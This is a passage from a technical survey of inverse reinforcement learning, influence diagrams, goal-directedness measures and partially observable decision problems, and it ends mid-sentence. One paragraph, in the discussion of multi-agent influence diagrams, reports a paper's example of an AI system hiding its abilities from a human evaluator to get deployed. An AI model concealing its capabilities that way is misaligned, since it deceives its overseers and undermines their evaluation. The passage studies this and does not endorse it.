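One remedy is to add the missing arrows and treat the chooser as if he remembered. If he really does forget, the model will be wrong. For example, it predicts that the absent-minded driver passes both exits on 40% of trips instead of 52%. Lauritzen and Nilsson's limited-memory influence diagrams allow for forgetting instead. In these diagrams, the arrows into a decision show exactly what the chooser knows, so he remembers something from an earlier decision only if it has an arrow into the current one.

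In the limited-memory version of the pig example, the breeder keeps no records and knows only the pig's age and the latest test result. Unlike the absent-minded driver, he knows which month it is, so he can use a different rule in each. Lauritzen and Nilsson solve the problem by single policy updating, which improves the policy for one decision at a time while holding the others fixed. They start with a breeder who treats at random, for an expected income of 644 kroner after paying for injections. The best rule for the third month is to treat if the test is positive, which raises the expected income to 667. Using the same rule in the second month raises it to 690, and never treating in the first month raises it to 727. Another round of updates doesn't change the policy.

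Keeping a full record of tests and treatments would raise the breeder's best possible figure by only 2 kroner, from 727 to 729, but the table needed to find the exact solution grows exponentially with the number of months. Because the problem is small, Lauritzen and Nilsson could check that 727 kroner was the best figure for any limited-memory strategy. Single policy updating by itself guarantees only that no change to a single decision would help.

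Liu and Ihler show how improving one decision at a time can get stuck. In their example, two decisions each take the value 0 or 1, and the utility is 1 if both are 1, 0.5 if both are 0, and 0 otherwise. If the first decision is known when the second is made, the best second decision is to match it, so the first should be 1. If neither is known when the other is made, setting both to 0 is a local maximum, because changing one lowers the utility to 0, although changing both would raise it to 1.

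Liu and Ihler also explain the difference in terms of entropy. They write the search for the best strategy as a maximisation that includes the joint entropy of all variables, minus the entropy of each decision given the information available when it is made. With perfect recall, the subtracted terms add up to the causal entropy of the decisions. By the chain rule, subtracting this from the joint entropy leaves the causal entropy of the uncertainty nodes, which is concave. Without perfect recall, the terms don't cancel, and the problem may have several local maxima. Liu and Ihler describe adding the missing arrows as a convex relaxation, an easier problem whose solution is at least as good. The absent-minded driver's 1.522 bits with memory are likewise an upper bound on the 1.466 bits he can reach without it.

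The difficulty of finding the best strategy depends partly on which arrows the modeller draws. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, which appeared online in 2013, shows that if the diagram includes every arrow that perfect recall requires, single policy updating finds the best strategy in one pass from the last decision to the first. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) proves that the problem is NP-complete without those arrows, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the diagrams grow. The problem remains NP-complete even if at most one path connects any two nodes and each variable has at most three values.

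Single policy updating could also be used with maximum causal entropy. With the weights fixed, the modeller updates one decision at a time and treats the others as uncertainty nodes. Each update has the usual exponential form. Ziebart and colleagues similarly updated their pursuit-evasion agents one at a time, which carries the same risk of missing the best solution.

### What causal arrows add

An ordinary influence diagram only has to give the right probabilities for each choice. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of a bet on a fair coin. On any given flip, the bet determines whether the bettor wins, but her chance of winning is 1/2 whether she picks heads or tails. A diagram that leaves out the coin therefore needs no arrow from the bet to the win.

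The opposite error also occurs. Suppose smoking and a gene both affect lung cancer, and the same gene and diet both affect heart disease. If the diagram leaves out the gene, it needs extra arrows to account for the link between cancer and heart disease. These create a path from smoking to heart disease, even though smoking has no effect on it in this example.

Heckerman and Shachter call an influence diagram causal if each uncertain variable would take the same value under any decisions that leave its parents' values unchanged. If such a diagram has no path from a decision to a variable, the decision has no effect on that variable. The converse does not hold, because the diagram may still contain a path from a decision to a variable that the decision does not affect.

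More recent work uses a stronger definition, in which every arrow represents a direct causal influence and the diagram correctly predicts the effects of any intervention. In the pig example, a diagram with arrows from health to test results can give the same probabilities as one with those arrows reversed, and either can be used to find the best treatment. But the reversed diagram would imply that faking a positive test could make the pig ill. An observer needs a causal diagram to predict how the breeder would respond if someone replaced the test.

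### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use causal diagrams to ask how well a given goal explains some behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning is used to find the goal that explains it best. They take their approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. They start with a causal graph that has no decisions or utilities. The modeller picks a variable that might be a decision, adds a hypothetical utility node, and checks whether treating the variable as a choice made for the sake of that utility improves the predictions.

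The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes three steps to define:

1. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, find the policy with the highest causal entropy at that level. In a Markov decision process, these policies come from the standard recursion with the utility multiplied by a single number β, the rationality parameter.
2. Choose the β whose policy π_β best predicts the observed policy π.
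3. Subtract the score of a forecaster who considers all actions equally likely.

As a formula, with n the number of available actions at each decision,

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(action | what is known) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where the sum is over decisions and the expected value is over the behaviour that π produces.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction is an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese, which corresponds to β = ln 2. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure allows a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying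 by the appropriate sign would make scores for avoidance negative.

Because β is fitted, doubling the utility does not change the score. If the utility were instead used directly as the reward in a maximum causal entropy policy, the score would depend on the utility's scale. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with average log probabilities of −0.13 for the original utility and −0.018 for the doubled one. These figures match the mouse that always goes to the cheese, although the surrounding text is about the mouse that goes to it 80% of the time. For that mouse, the figures would be −0.53 and −0.82, so doubling the utility would make the prediction worse than guessing.

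The measure is also zero if no causal path leads from the decision to the utility. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the one with the highest entropy chooses at random. If the modeller doesn't know which utility to test, she can pick some target variables and use the highest score for any utility that depends only on them. If a decision affects a distant target only through some intermediate variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as for the target. A system that pursues a goal for next week will therefore also appear to pursue one for tomorrow.

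In a Markov decision process, the score for a known utility depends on the policy only through its expected utility. This follows from the argument for the worst-case guarantee, in which the luck terms average to zero. For example, a mouse that always reaches cheese on the left but reaches cheese on the right only 60% of the time also scores 0.19. A forecaster could predict this mouse better by treating left and right differently, but there is no basis in the utility for doing so.

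### The algorithm and the experiments

For a known utility, the algorithm is the standard fitting algorithm with one feature, the utility, and one weight, β. It adjusts β until the fitted policy has the same expected utility as the observed policy, then returns the improvement over guessing. For an unknown utility, a neural network represents it, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters along with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

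MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without entering the cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square further up than intended. The goal is worth 10 points, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. One experiment made the goal easier to reach by extending it from one square to four. Another used policies that take a random action some of the time and the optimal action otherwise.

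| Policy | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 30% of the time | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |

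MacDermott and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness towards the real reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The scores mostly support this, though the score is higher for four squares than for three. The score for the best reward found stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for just those squares explains its behaviour better than the real reward does.

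If the network can represent the environment's reward, the best reward should score at least 37.8, but the search in the first row averaged only 34.3, which is below that lower bound.

The scores fall quickly once the policy includes some random actions. Even the lowest score for an optimal policy, 16.8, is seven times the score for a policy that is random only 10% of the time. This is probably because a single random step near the cliff can reduce utility so much. The score for a known reward depends only on expected utility, so a few such mistakes can make a mostly optimal policy look almost aimless. The score for the best reward found falls less steeply, since the search can choose a reward that penalizes those mistakes less.

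MacDermott and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary and list several limits:

- The algorithms need to run other policies in the environment, so recorded behaviour alone is not enough.
- The calculation may be impractical in problems with many variables.
- The choice of variables can decide the result. Any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it produces would reveal little. If the modeller overlooks the variable that the system really cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.
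- Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if they differ in an early action that leads them to different parts of the environment.

They suggest that also measuring behaviour under interventions might reduce the last problem. For example, a mouse that runs left because the cheese is usually there looks as if it wants cheese, until someone moves the cheese and the mouse still runs left. This test needs a causal diagram because it concerns behaviour after a change that may never have occurred in the recorded data.

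### Objections and later work

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. Some of their examples are less troubling than they suggest. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so no behaviour is better than any other at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse a score of zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in this maze, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. This would matter if the score were a share of the maximum, but MacDermott and colleagues treat it as an amount of evidence, and no behaviour in a maze without cheese is evidence of wanting cheese. The same is true of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result may depend on how the modeller draws the diagram,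 but if every policy has the same expected utility, the score is zero in any diagram.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece or any piece, and might want to eat it now or only to have it. In a simple maze, all of these goals predict the same behaviour. A similar problem arose in CliffWorld. When the goal covered four squares, the reward that best explained the agent's behaviour was not the one the agent had been optimised for.

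They also object that the measure treats everything except one agent as a fixed environment. If two mice compete for the cheese and each watches the other, each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons. Modelling this as a game requires assumptions about what the mice know and whether they cooperate, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The modeller could hold the second mouse's policy fixed and measure the first as usual, but the result might no longer apply if the second mouse adapted.

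Rajcic and Søgaard describe a different approach by Everitt and colleagues, who try to separate a system's goals from its abilities. They measure what the system can do in controlled settings, work out the best it could achieve on a task with those abilities, and compare that with what it actually does. A system would score low if it did worse than its abilities allow, but not if it did poorly only because its abilities are limited.

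Multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) extend influence diagrams by giving each agent its own decisions and utilities, but they assume that all agents know the true diagram. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption and lets each agent have its own diagram of the situation and its own beliefs about the other agents' diagrams. In the paper's example, a human can already see an AI system's abilities and tests whether the system is honest about them. The system wrongly believes that she can't see its abilities and that she will deploy it only if they are low. When its abilities are high, it therefore hides them, and she rejects it for lying, although she would have deployed it if it had told the truth.

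## When the demonstrator sees only part of the situation

In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the current state before each action. The breeder in the earlier example sees only the results of imperfect tests of the pig's health. To infer his reward, an observer has to model what he knew as well as what he did.

### Partially observable decision processes

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and a table of observation probabilities to a Markov decision process, where P(o|s) is the chance of seeing o when the hidden state is s. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the state then changes with the usual transition probabilities. The reward still depends on the true state. For the breeder, the state is the pig's health, the observation is the test result, and the action is to inject or not. Choi and Kim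 (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, also let the observation depend on the last action, which covers tests that give a result only if someone orders them.

The agent's choices can depend only on the observations so far and her own earlier actions. Observations therefore take the place of states in her policy, P(A||O), and in the causal entropy:

H(A||O) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | O₁…Oₜ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁).

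Ziebart and colleagues maximise H(A||O), the entropy of the actions causally conditioned on the observations, while matching feature totals. The features can still refer to the hidden state. Like the states in the fully observed case, observations arrive one at a time and depend partly on earlier actions. The earlier derivation therefore still works once the modeller averages out the hidden states, the same step that reduced an influence diagram to the standard problem.

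### A guess based on a noisy signal

A small example shows what goes wrong if the observer skips this step. A fair coin flip determines a hidden fact, W. The demonstrator sees a signal that matches W 80% of the time, then guesses W. She earns 5 if she is right and nothing otherwise.

Following the signal has an expected reward of 0.8 · 5 = 4, and going against it has an expected reward of 1. The maximum causal entropy policy follows the signal with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹) = 0.953. Her guess then matches W with probability 0.8 · 0.953 + 0.2 · 0.047 = 0.772.

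An observer who knows the signal's accuracy can recover the reward from this one total, without a record of the signals. If p is the probability of following the signal, then 0.2 + 0.6p = 0.772, so p = 0.953 and the log odds are 3. Following the signal is worth 0.6θ more than going against it, so 0.6θ = 3 and θ = 5.

Another observer assumes that the demonstrator could see W. In his model, she chooses between a guess worth θ and a guess worth 0, and picks the better one 77.2% of the time, so he infers a reward of θ = ln(0.772/0.228) = 1.22. He wrongly attributes the signal's errors to a weak preference for the right answer. He also overestimates how random her choices are, giving them 0.775 bits of entropy when H(A||O) is only 0.275 bits.

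The demonstrator can't match W more than 80% of the time, however much she cares about being right, so he will never infer a reward above ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

A learner who maximises the reward would follow the signal under either estimate. The error matters when the learner must weigh correct guesses against something else. For example, a perfect signal would raise the chance of a correct guess from 0.8 to 1. That increase is worth 1 if the reward for a correct guess is 5, but only 0.24 if the reward is 1.22. If the perfect signal cost 0.5, a learner with the wrong estimate of 1.22 would refuse to buy it.

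### Updating a belief

The demonstrator in this example needs only one probability, the 0.8 that she gives to the signal being right. In longer problems, the agent can summarise everything she has seen in a belief state, b(s), the probabilities that she assigns to the hidden state given her observations and actions so far. After action a and new observation o, the updated belief is

b′(s′) = P(o|s′) Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s) / P(o|b,a),

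where the sum is over the old state s. The sum predicts where the hidden state has moved. The factor P(o|s′) then favours states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

After one positive test, the breeder's pig is ill with probability 0.47. If he doesn't inject it, the probability that it will be ill next month is 0.47 · 0.9 + 0.53 · 0.2 = 0.53, and a second positive test raises this to 0.90. If he does inject it, the probability is 0.29, and a second positive test raises this to only 0.76.

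The injection changes his belief because it changes the pig. His decision to inject, considered only as a decision, tells him nothing about the pig's health. By Bayes's rule,

P(sₜ | o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ) = b(sₜ) · P(aₜ | sₜ, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁) / P(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁).

The demonstrator chooses aₜ using only his observations and past actions, so once those are known, knowing the hidden state does not help predict aₜ. The two probabilities of aₜ are therefore equal, and they cancel to leave b(sₜ).

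The cancellation works only for someone who has the same observations as the demonstrator. In the guessing example, an outsider who sees only the guess should give it a 77.2% chance of being right. The demonstrator knows the signal, so if she guesses against it, she should give her guess only a 20% chance of being right. Treating her own guess as new evidence would be the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

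### Running the recursion on beliefs

Ziebart and colleagues write the policy as a function of the full history. If the features are sums of per-step features f(s,a), it can be a function of the belief instead, and the first line of the standard recursion becomes

Qₜ(b,a) = Σ b(s) θ · f(s,a) + Σ P(o|b,a) Vₜ₊₁(b′).

The sums are over hidden states and next observations, and b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. V and the policy follow from Q as before, with b in place of s.

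We prove that nothing is lost by working backward from the last step, where the expected reward of each action is Σ b(s) θ · f(s,a), which depends on the history only through b. Assume that the value at step t + 1 also depends on the history only through the belief at that step. At step t, the belief and the action determine the expected reward, the probability of every next observation, and the belief that each observation would lead to, so they determine Q. The belief alone therefore determines V and the policy. By induction, two histories with the same belief at the same step have the same action probabilities.

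The reward from earlier steps still cancels, even though the agent may not know how much she has earned. Her current choice gives her no evidence about the past, so her estimate of that reward is the same for every action she could take now.

Three conditions have to hold:

- The observer and the demonstrator both know the correct transition and observation probabilities. If she trusts a test more than she should, the observer's recursion will run on beliefs that she never had.
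- The features are sums over steps. A feature such as "the pig was ill in month 1 and in month 4" needs a joint probability for both months, which the belief about the present month doesn't contain. As before, adding the earlier health to the state fixes this.
- The demonstrator remembers her observations and actions, or at least the belief they led to. If she forgot the signal but remembered her guess, the guess would become evidence for her too.

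The recursion also gives information a value, even though no feature rewards it. Suppose the demonstrator can first choose, without penalty, whether to look at the signal. If she doesn't look, both guesses have an expected reward of 2.5 and the value is ln(2e^2.5) = 3.19. If she looks, the value is ln(e⁴ + e¹) = 4.05. The difference is 0.86, so she looks about 70% of the time. An observer who assumes she can see W anyway has no reason to expect this preference, and will conclude that she enjoys looking, with a weight of 0.86.

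### The cost of long histories

With two possible test results and two possible actions each month, the breeder can face 2 histories at his first decision, 8 at his second and 32 at his third. At a tenth decision he could face 524,288. Using beliefs in place of histories leaves fewer cases to handle when many histories lead to the same belief. Ten signals about a fixed W can arrive in 1,024 sequences but lead to only 11 beliefs, because only the number of signals for each side matters. The pig's health changes from month to month, so the order of the results matters as well, and nearly every history may lead to a different belief.

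In ordinary POMDP planning over a finite number of steps, the best achievable value is the maximum of a finite set of linear functions of the belief, so a program can store those functions instead of a value for every belief. The softened maximum makes the value function curved, so no finite set of linear functions can represent it exactly. The function is still convex, so extra information by itself never lowers the value on average.

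Programs therefore use approximations. Some compute values only for a sample of beliefs that the agent is likely to reach. Others replace the belief with a finite-state controller. This is a small set of memory nodes, each with an action and a rule for choosing the next node after each observation. If the state is continuous, a program can approximate the belief by a bell curve and update its mean and spread with an extended Kalman filter, which treats the dynamics as locally linear.

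Maximum causal entropy in a POMDP is still a convex problem if the unknowns are the entries of P(A||O) for complete histories, though it is usually far too large to solve. It becomes non-convex when the policy has to work with less memory, as it did for the absent-minded driver. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) formulates the problem as non-convex and attributes this to an "intrinsic nonconvexity" of finding POMDP policies, which seems too strong as a general statement. In the later version of the method, Djeumou and colleagues narrow the search by letting the modeller state task requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always avoid this" or "eventually reach that".

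### The vehicle-repair experiment

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum causal entropy with hidden states on a simulated mechanic who has to repair a car that won't start. They took their model of the car from earlier work on fault detection. It is a Bayesian network, a causal graph with a probability table for each part. Each part either works or doesn't. The battery also has an age, and its chance of failure rises exponentially with age. The other links are deterministic, and a part fails if anything it depends on fails.

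The mechanic can test a part, which reveals its condition, or repair it, which may also get the parts that depend on it working again. Each action has three features: the cost to the owner, the profit for the mechanic and the time it takes. The weights on these features describe the mechanic's priorities. An honest mechanic would keep the owner's costs low, an overbooked one would save time, and a less ethical one would favor profit.

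To generate the data, the researchers fixed a set of weights and computed the expected future value of every action under the optimal policy. At each step until the car worked, they added Gaussian noise to these values, and the mechanic took the action with the highest noisy value. They compared maximum causal entropy with a Markov model that predicts actions in proportion to how often they occurred in the training data, adding a small amount to each count so that no action has zero probability.

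Maximum causal entropy had a lower error rate and lower perplexity throughout, even with a tenth of the training data. Its error rate soon reached the minimum set by the noise in the mechanic's choices. Ziebart and colleagues report these results only as plotted curves.

The baseline was weak because the Markov model had no access to the network or the three features. The experiment also didn't include a model in which the mechanic can see every fault, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from handling hidden states. The results do provide some evidence of robustness, since the predictions were good even though Gaussian noise on optimal values doesn't produce exactly the exponential policy that the method fits.

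### Demonstrators with unknown or mistaken beliefs

Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of inverse reinforcement learning, which Choi and Kim quote, required measurements of the agent's sensory inputs as well as its behaviour. Most later work avoided modelling these inputs by assuming that the agent sees the state. Choi and Kim included them but kept the rest of the problem simple. They assumed that the observer knows the transition and observation probabilities, the expert acts optimally, and only the reward is unknown.

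When the expert's policy is a finite-state controller, one approach is to look for a reward under which no alternative policy does better. There are infinitely many alternatives, so most of the work is finding a small set worth checking. In one test problem, an agent has to visit a priest to find out which of two places is heaven and which is hell. The simplest version of the approach would have compared 4.63 × 10¹⁵ alternatives, and the best version needed 3,260.

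In four of five test problems, the best policy for the inferred reward earned as much of the true reward as the expert did. In the fifth, where a rover decides which rocks to sample, it scored 13.42 less than the expert. When the observer has recorded runs instead of the expert's policy, the program must solve a new POMDP for every candidate reward, and solving these POMDPs took 79% of the computing time on average.

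Choi and Kim also show why comparing the numerical values of two reward functions is a poor test. In the Tiger problem, an agent chooses between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen for a hint first.

| Reward | Listening | Correct door | Tiger's door | Distance from true reward | Value of best policy under true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | 10 | −100 | 0 | 1.93 |
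| First alternative | −1 | 5.68 | −100 | 6.10 | 1.93 |
| Second alternative | 3.05 | 10 | −100 | 5.73 | 1.02 |

The second alternative is closer to the true reward, but it rewards the agent for listening and changes the best policy, whereas the first leaves the best policy unchanged.

*Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* instead uses the demonstrations to estimate the model, assuming that the expert knows the true model and acts optimally.

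Animals may not know the true model of their world. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) presents a method for inferring an animal's assumed dynamics and its rewards together, with a foraging task as the example. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues extend the method to continuous movement in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020). They assume that an animal picks the best action according to its own, possibly wrong, model of the world, and call this "rational but not optimal". The experimenter knows the real dynamics and records states and actions, but cannot observe what the animal perceived or believed.

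Kwon and colleagues first train a pair of neural networks on simulated tasks. One network estimates the value of an action, and the other chooses actions. Both receive the parameters of the agent's internal model as an extra input, so a single pair can represent agents with different beliefs and rewards. The researchers then search for the parameters that make the recorded behaviour most likely. Because the record doesn't include the agent's observations, the program repeatedly samples observations that would fit the behaviour and improves the parameters to match. They report that this recovers the true parameters of simulated agents in a firefly-catching task that neuroscientists also use with animals.

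Their agents always take the best action for their belief, so any unexplained variation must come from noise in perception, whereas maximum causal entropy attributes it to the choice of action. The difference matters when nobody has recorded the signals. In the guessing example, an observer who assumes a deterministic demonstrator would conclude from the 77.2% of correct guesses that the signal is right 77.2% of the time, and could infer nothing about the reward except that it is positive.

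An agent's beliefs can also be imprecise because precise ones take effort. In *Frugal inference for control*, the agent knows exactly how the world works but incurs a penalty proportional to the mutual information between the hidden state and its belief, so it may be rational to keep only a rough belief. An observer who assumed a precise belief would probably mistake the agent's reduced effort on inference for indifference to the outcome.

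### Separating perceptual uncertainty from costs

In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) model an agent that has noisy perception and can also act randomly, following a maximum causal entropy policy. The researcher records only the states, such as the position of a hand, and not the muscle commands.

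The state and the agent's belief together form a Markov process, but the recorded states alone don't, because an earlier state may have shaped a belief that still affects the agent's movements. The method therefore keeps a probability distribution over the agent's belief. At each step it predicts the next state and belief together, scores the prediction against the recorded state, and then uses that state to update the distribution. Straub and colleagues make this fast by approximating all the distributions as Gaussian and the dynamics as locally linear.

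They tested the method on reaching with an arm, walking to a target, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. For each task they drew 100 random sets of parameters, such as the penalty on effort and the amount of noise in movement and perception, and simulated 50 runs per set. The baseline was maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning for an agent who sees the true state. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true parameter value.

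| Task | Method with beliefs | Baseline without beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Navigation | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Cart and pole | 0.41 | 3.82 |

All the data are simulated, even for the two tasks that people do in experiments, and the simulated agents perceive and plan as the method assumes. The baseline also had to estimate the missing commands, although in the reaching task its noise estimates stayed poor even when the researchers supplied the true commands. These results don't count against maximising H(A||O), because the baseline maximises the entropy of actions given states the agent couldn't see.

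A further test resembles the choice of whether to look at the signal. An agent crosses a room to a target but perceives its own position well only near a light, so it detours to the light first. An observer could explain the detour by poor perception in the dark or by a liking for light. In the example Straub and colleagues plot, the agent has no liking for light, and their method correctly attributes the detour to perception. The baseline attributes it to a preference for that part of the room.

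The results in the appendix are less encouraging. Over 100 random sets of parameters, the two methods estimated the preference for light about equally well, and the baseline located the target more accurately. The new method was clearly better only at estimating the perceptual noise, where the baseline failed completely. It probably had no clear advantage in estimating the preference for light because an agent that plans for its own uncertainty goes to the light anyway. In Straub and colleagues' simulations, adding a preference for light hardly changes the agent's path, so the recorded path contains little information about that preference.

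### When beliefs and rewards cannot be told apart

An action's expected reward is Σ b(s) r(s,a), so beliefs and rewards affect behaviour only through their product. Different pairs of beliefs and rewards can have the same product, as in the two cases from the guessing example.

In the first case, the observer has a record of W and the guesses but not the signals, and doesn't know how accurate the signal was. The only statistic available is that 77.2% of the guesses match W. In the second case, the observer also has the signals and sees that the demonstrator follows them 95.3% of the time, but doesn't know how accurate she believes they are. If she believes their accuracy is q, her log odds of following the signal, which are about 3, equal (2q − 1)θ.

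| Accuracy | Inferred reward if this is the real accuracy and the signals are unrecorded | Inferred reward if she believes in this accuracy and the signals are recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 7.46 | 5.36 |
| 0.80 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.85 | 2.96 | 4.29 |
| 0.90 | 2.07 | 3.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.22 | 3.00 |

Every row in a column fits that column's record equally well, and more data of the same kind would not tell the rows apart. The observer needs a situation in which the belief changes but the reward does not. If an experimenter openly showed the demonstrator W on some rounds, the log odds of a correct guess on those rounds would equal θ. With a reward of 5 she would make about one mistake in 150 such rounds, and with a reward of 3 about one in 21, so a few hundred rounds would usually be enough to tell these two rewards apart.

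Recording more signals of the same kind can also fail if the demonstrator is optimal. Suppose that she believes W is heads with probability 2/3 before seeing any signal, and that a correct guess of heads earns 3.75 while a correct guess of tails earns 7.5. The higher reward for tails offsets her lower belief in it, so after any signal, however accurate, her best guess is the same as that of a demonstrator who believes the coin is fair and earns 5 for either correct guess. More generally, in any single decision about a fixed hidden fact, the best choice after any signal stays the same if we multiply each state's initial probability by some positive factor, divide the rewards in that state by the same factor, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

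If the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy policy, her choices would reveal which explanation is correct. With the lopsided beliefs and rewards, she would follow a heads signal 92.4% of the time and a tails signal 97.7% of the time, instead of 95.3% for both. The observer can separate the two explanations only because the demonstrator's mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, at exactly the rate the policy assumes. If her mistakes have another cause, such as carelessness unrelated to the stakes, the observer will still get a definite answer, but it may be wrong.

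## When the record of the demonstrations is noisy or incomplete

The observer's recording may have gaps or errors even when the demonstrator sees everything relevant to her choices. For example, a camera may lose sight of a car behind a building, or a sensor may log the wrong action. The demonstrator's policy still depends on the true states, so the observer should still maximise H(A||S), but he no longer knows the feature totals that the policy has to match.

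Let x be all the states and actions in a run, and let y be what the observer recorded. The recording probability P(y|x) is the chance of record y when the actual run was x.

### Totals that depend on the policy

Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between actions 0 and 1, and the only feature counts the times she chooses 1. The feature's weight is then the difference in reward between the two actions. The log is wrong 10% of the time, and 74% of its entries are 1.

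An observer who trusts the log infers a reward gap of ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.046. But if p is the real probability of action 1, the log should show a 1 with probability

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.74,

so p = 0.8 and the gap is ln 4 = 1.386. Random errors pull the recorded rate towards one half, which makes her preference look weaker than it is.

With one action, the observer can solve for p directly. In longer runs, a record may fit millions of different courses of events, so he has to average over them:

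F̂ = Σ P̃(y) Σ P(x|y) F(x).

Here P̃(y) is the share of runs with record y, and the inner sum is over everything that could have happened. By Bayes's rule, P(x|y) is proportional to P(y|x) · P(x), and P(x) includes the policy the observer is trying to find. For example, a logged 1 is correct with probability 0.973 if p is 0.8, but only 0.9 if p is 0.5.

Bogert, Gui and Doshi (2022), in *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, point out that the unknown policy now appears on both sides of the feature constraint, which makes the constraint nonlinear. In the example, p = 0, p = 0.8 and p = 1 each reproduce their own corrected total. An observer who is certain that she never chooses 1, for instance, will dismiss every logged 1 as an error, so his corrected total will be zero, as he assumed. The allowed set is not convex, because the average of the solutions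 0 and 1 is 0.5, which gives a corrected total of 0.692 and so is not a solution. Maximizing entropy still gives the right answer here, p = 0.8, because the policies with p = 0 and p = 1 have no entropy.

### Expectation-maximisation

The usual way to solve the problem is expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting models to incomplete data:

1. Pick starting weights and compute their policy.
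2. Use this policy, the dynamics and the recording probabilities to infer P(x|y) for each record.
3. Recompute the feature totals F̂.
4. Refit the weights to these totals with the standard fitting algorithm.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the weights no longer change.

The table starts from the logged rate of 0.74.

| Round | Assumed p | Chance of action 1 if the log shows 1 | Chance of action 1 if the log shows 0 | New total | New reward gap |
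|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.962 | 0.240 | 0.775 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.969 | 0.276 | 0.789 | 1.317 |
| 3 | 0.789 | 0.971 | 0.293 | 0.795 | 1.354 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.308 | 0.800 | 1.386 |

Each round removes more than half of the remaining error in p, but the correction does not replace the lost information. The observer needs about 1.9 times as many entries to estimate p as precisely as he could from a perfect log.

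Bogert and colleagues derive the procedure from a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the records. The bound equals the log-likelihood at the current weights, and refitting raises the bound, so the likelihood can't fall. This proof assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its weighted feature total. A maximum causal entropy policy doesn't have this form when the dynamics are random. Refitting by maximum likelihood, with each inferred action weighted by its probability, would restore the guarantee. The two kinds of refit should nearly agree when the record is large.

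Even with the guarantee, the procedure may stop at a local maximum. Suppose the demonstrator makes two independent choices, each with the same probability p of being 1, and the log shows only whether they matched. They match 68% of the time, which is consistent with both p = 0.8 and p = 0.2. The procedure ends at 0.8 if the starting weight is positive and at 0.2 if it is negative. The standard fitting algorithm starts with a weight of zero, which in this case never changes.

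In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, Bogert (2016) therefore repeats the procedure from several random starting points and keeps the solution with the highest entropy. *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) describes the same rule. This rule doesn't help with the matching choices, because both solutions have the same entropy. In other problems, the highest-entropy solution may fit the records less well than another, so it seems safer to compare likelihoods first.

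### The rule on hindsight

To infer what happened at one step, the observer should use the whole record, including what came later, but the modelled policy may use only what the demonstrator knew at that step. Letting the policy use later information as well would bring back the error that causal conditioning was designed to avoid.

Take the original driver, who uses the bridge on half of mornings, and suppose the camera at the junction is broken, so the observer has a record of the traffic but not of her route. On a morning with a jam, he should infer that she took the bridge with probability 2/3, and on a clear morning with probability 2/5. Jams occur on 3/8 of mornings, so his estimate of how often she takes the bridge is

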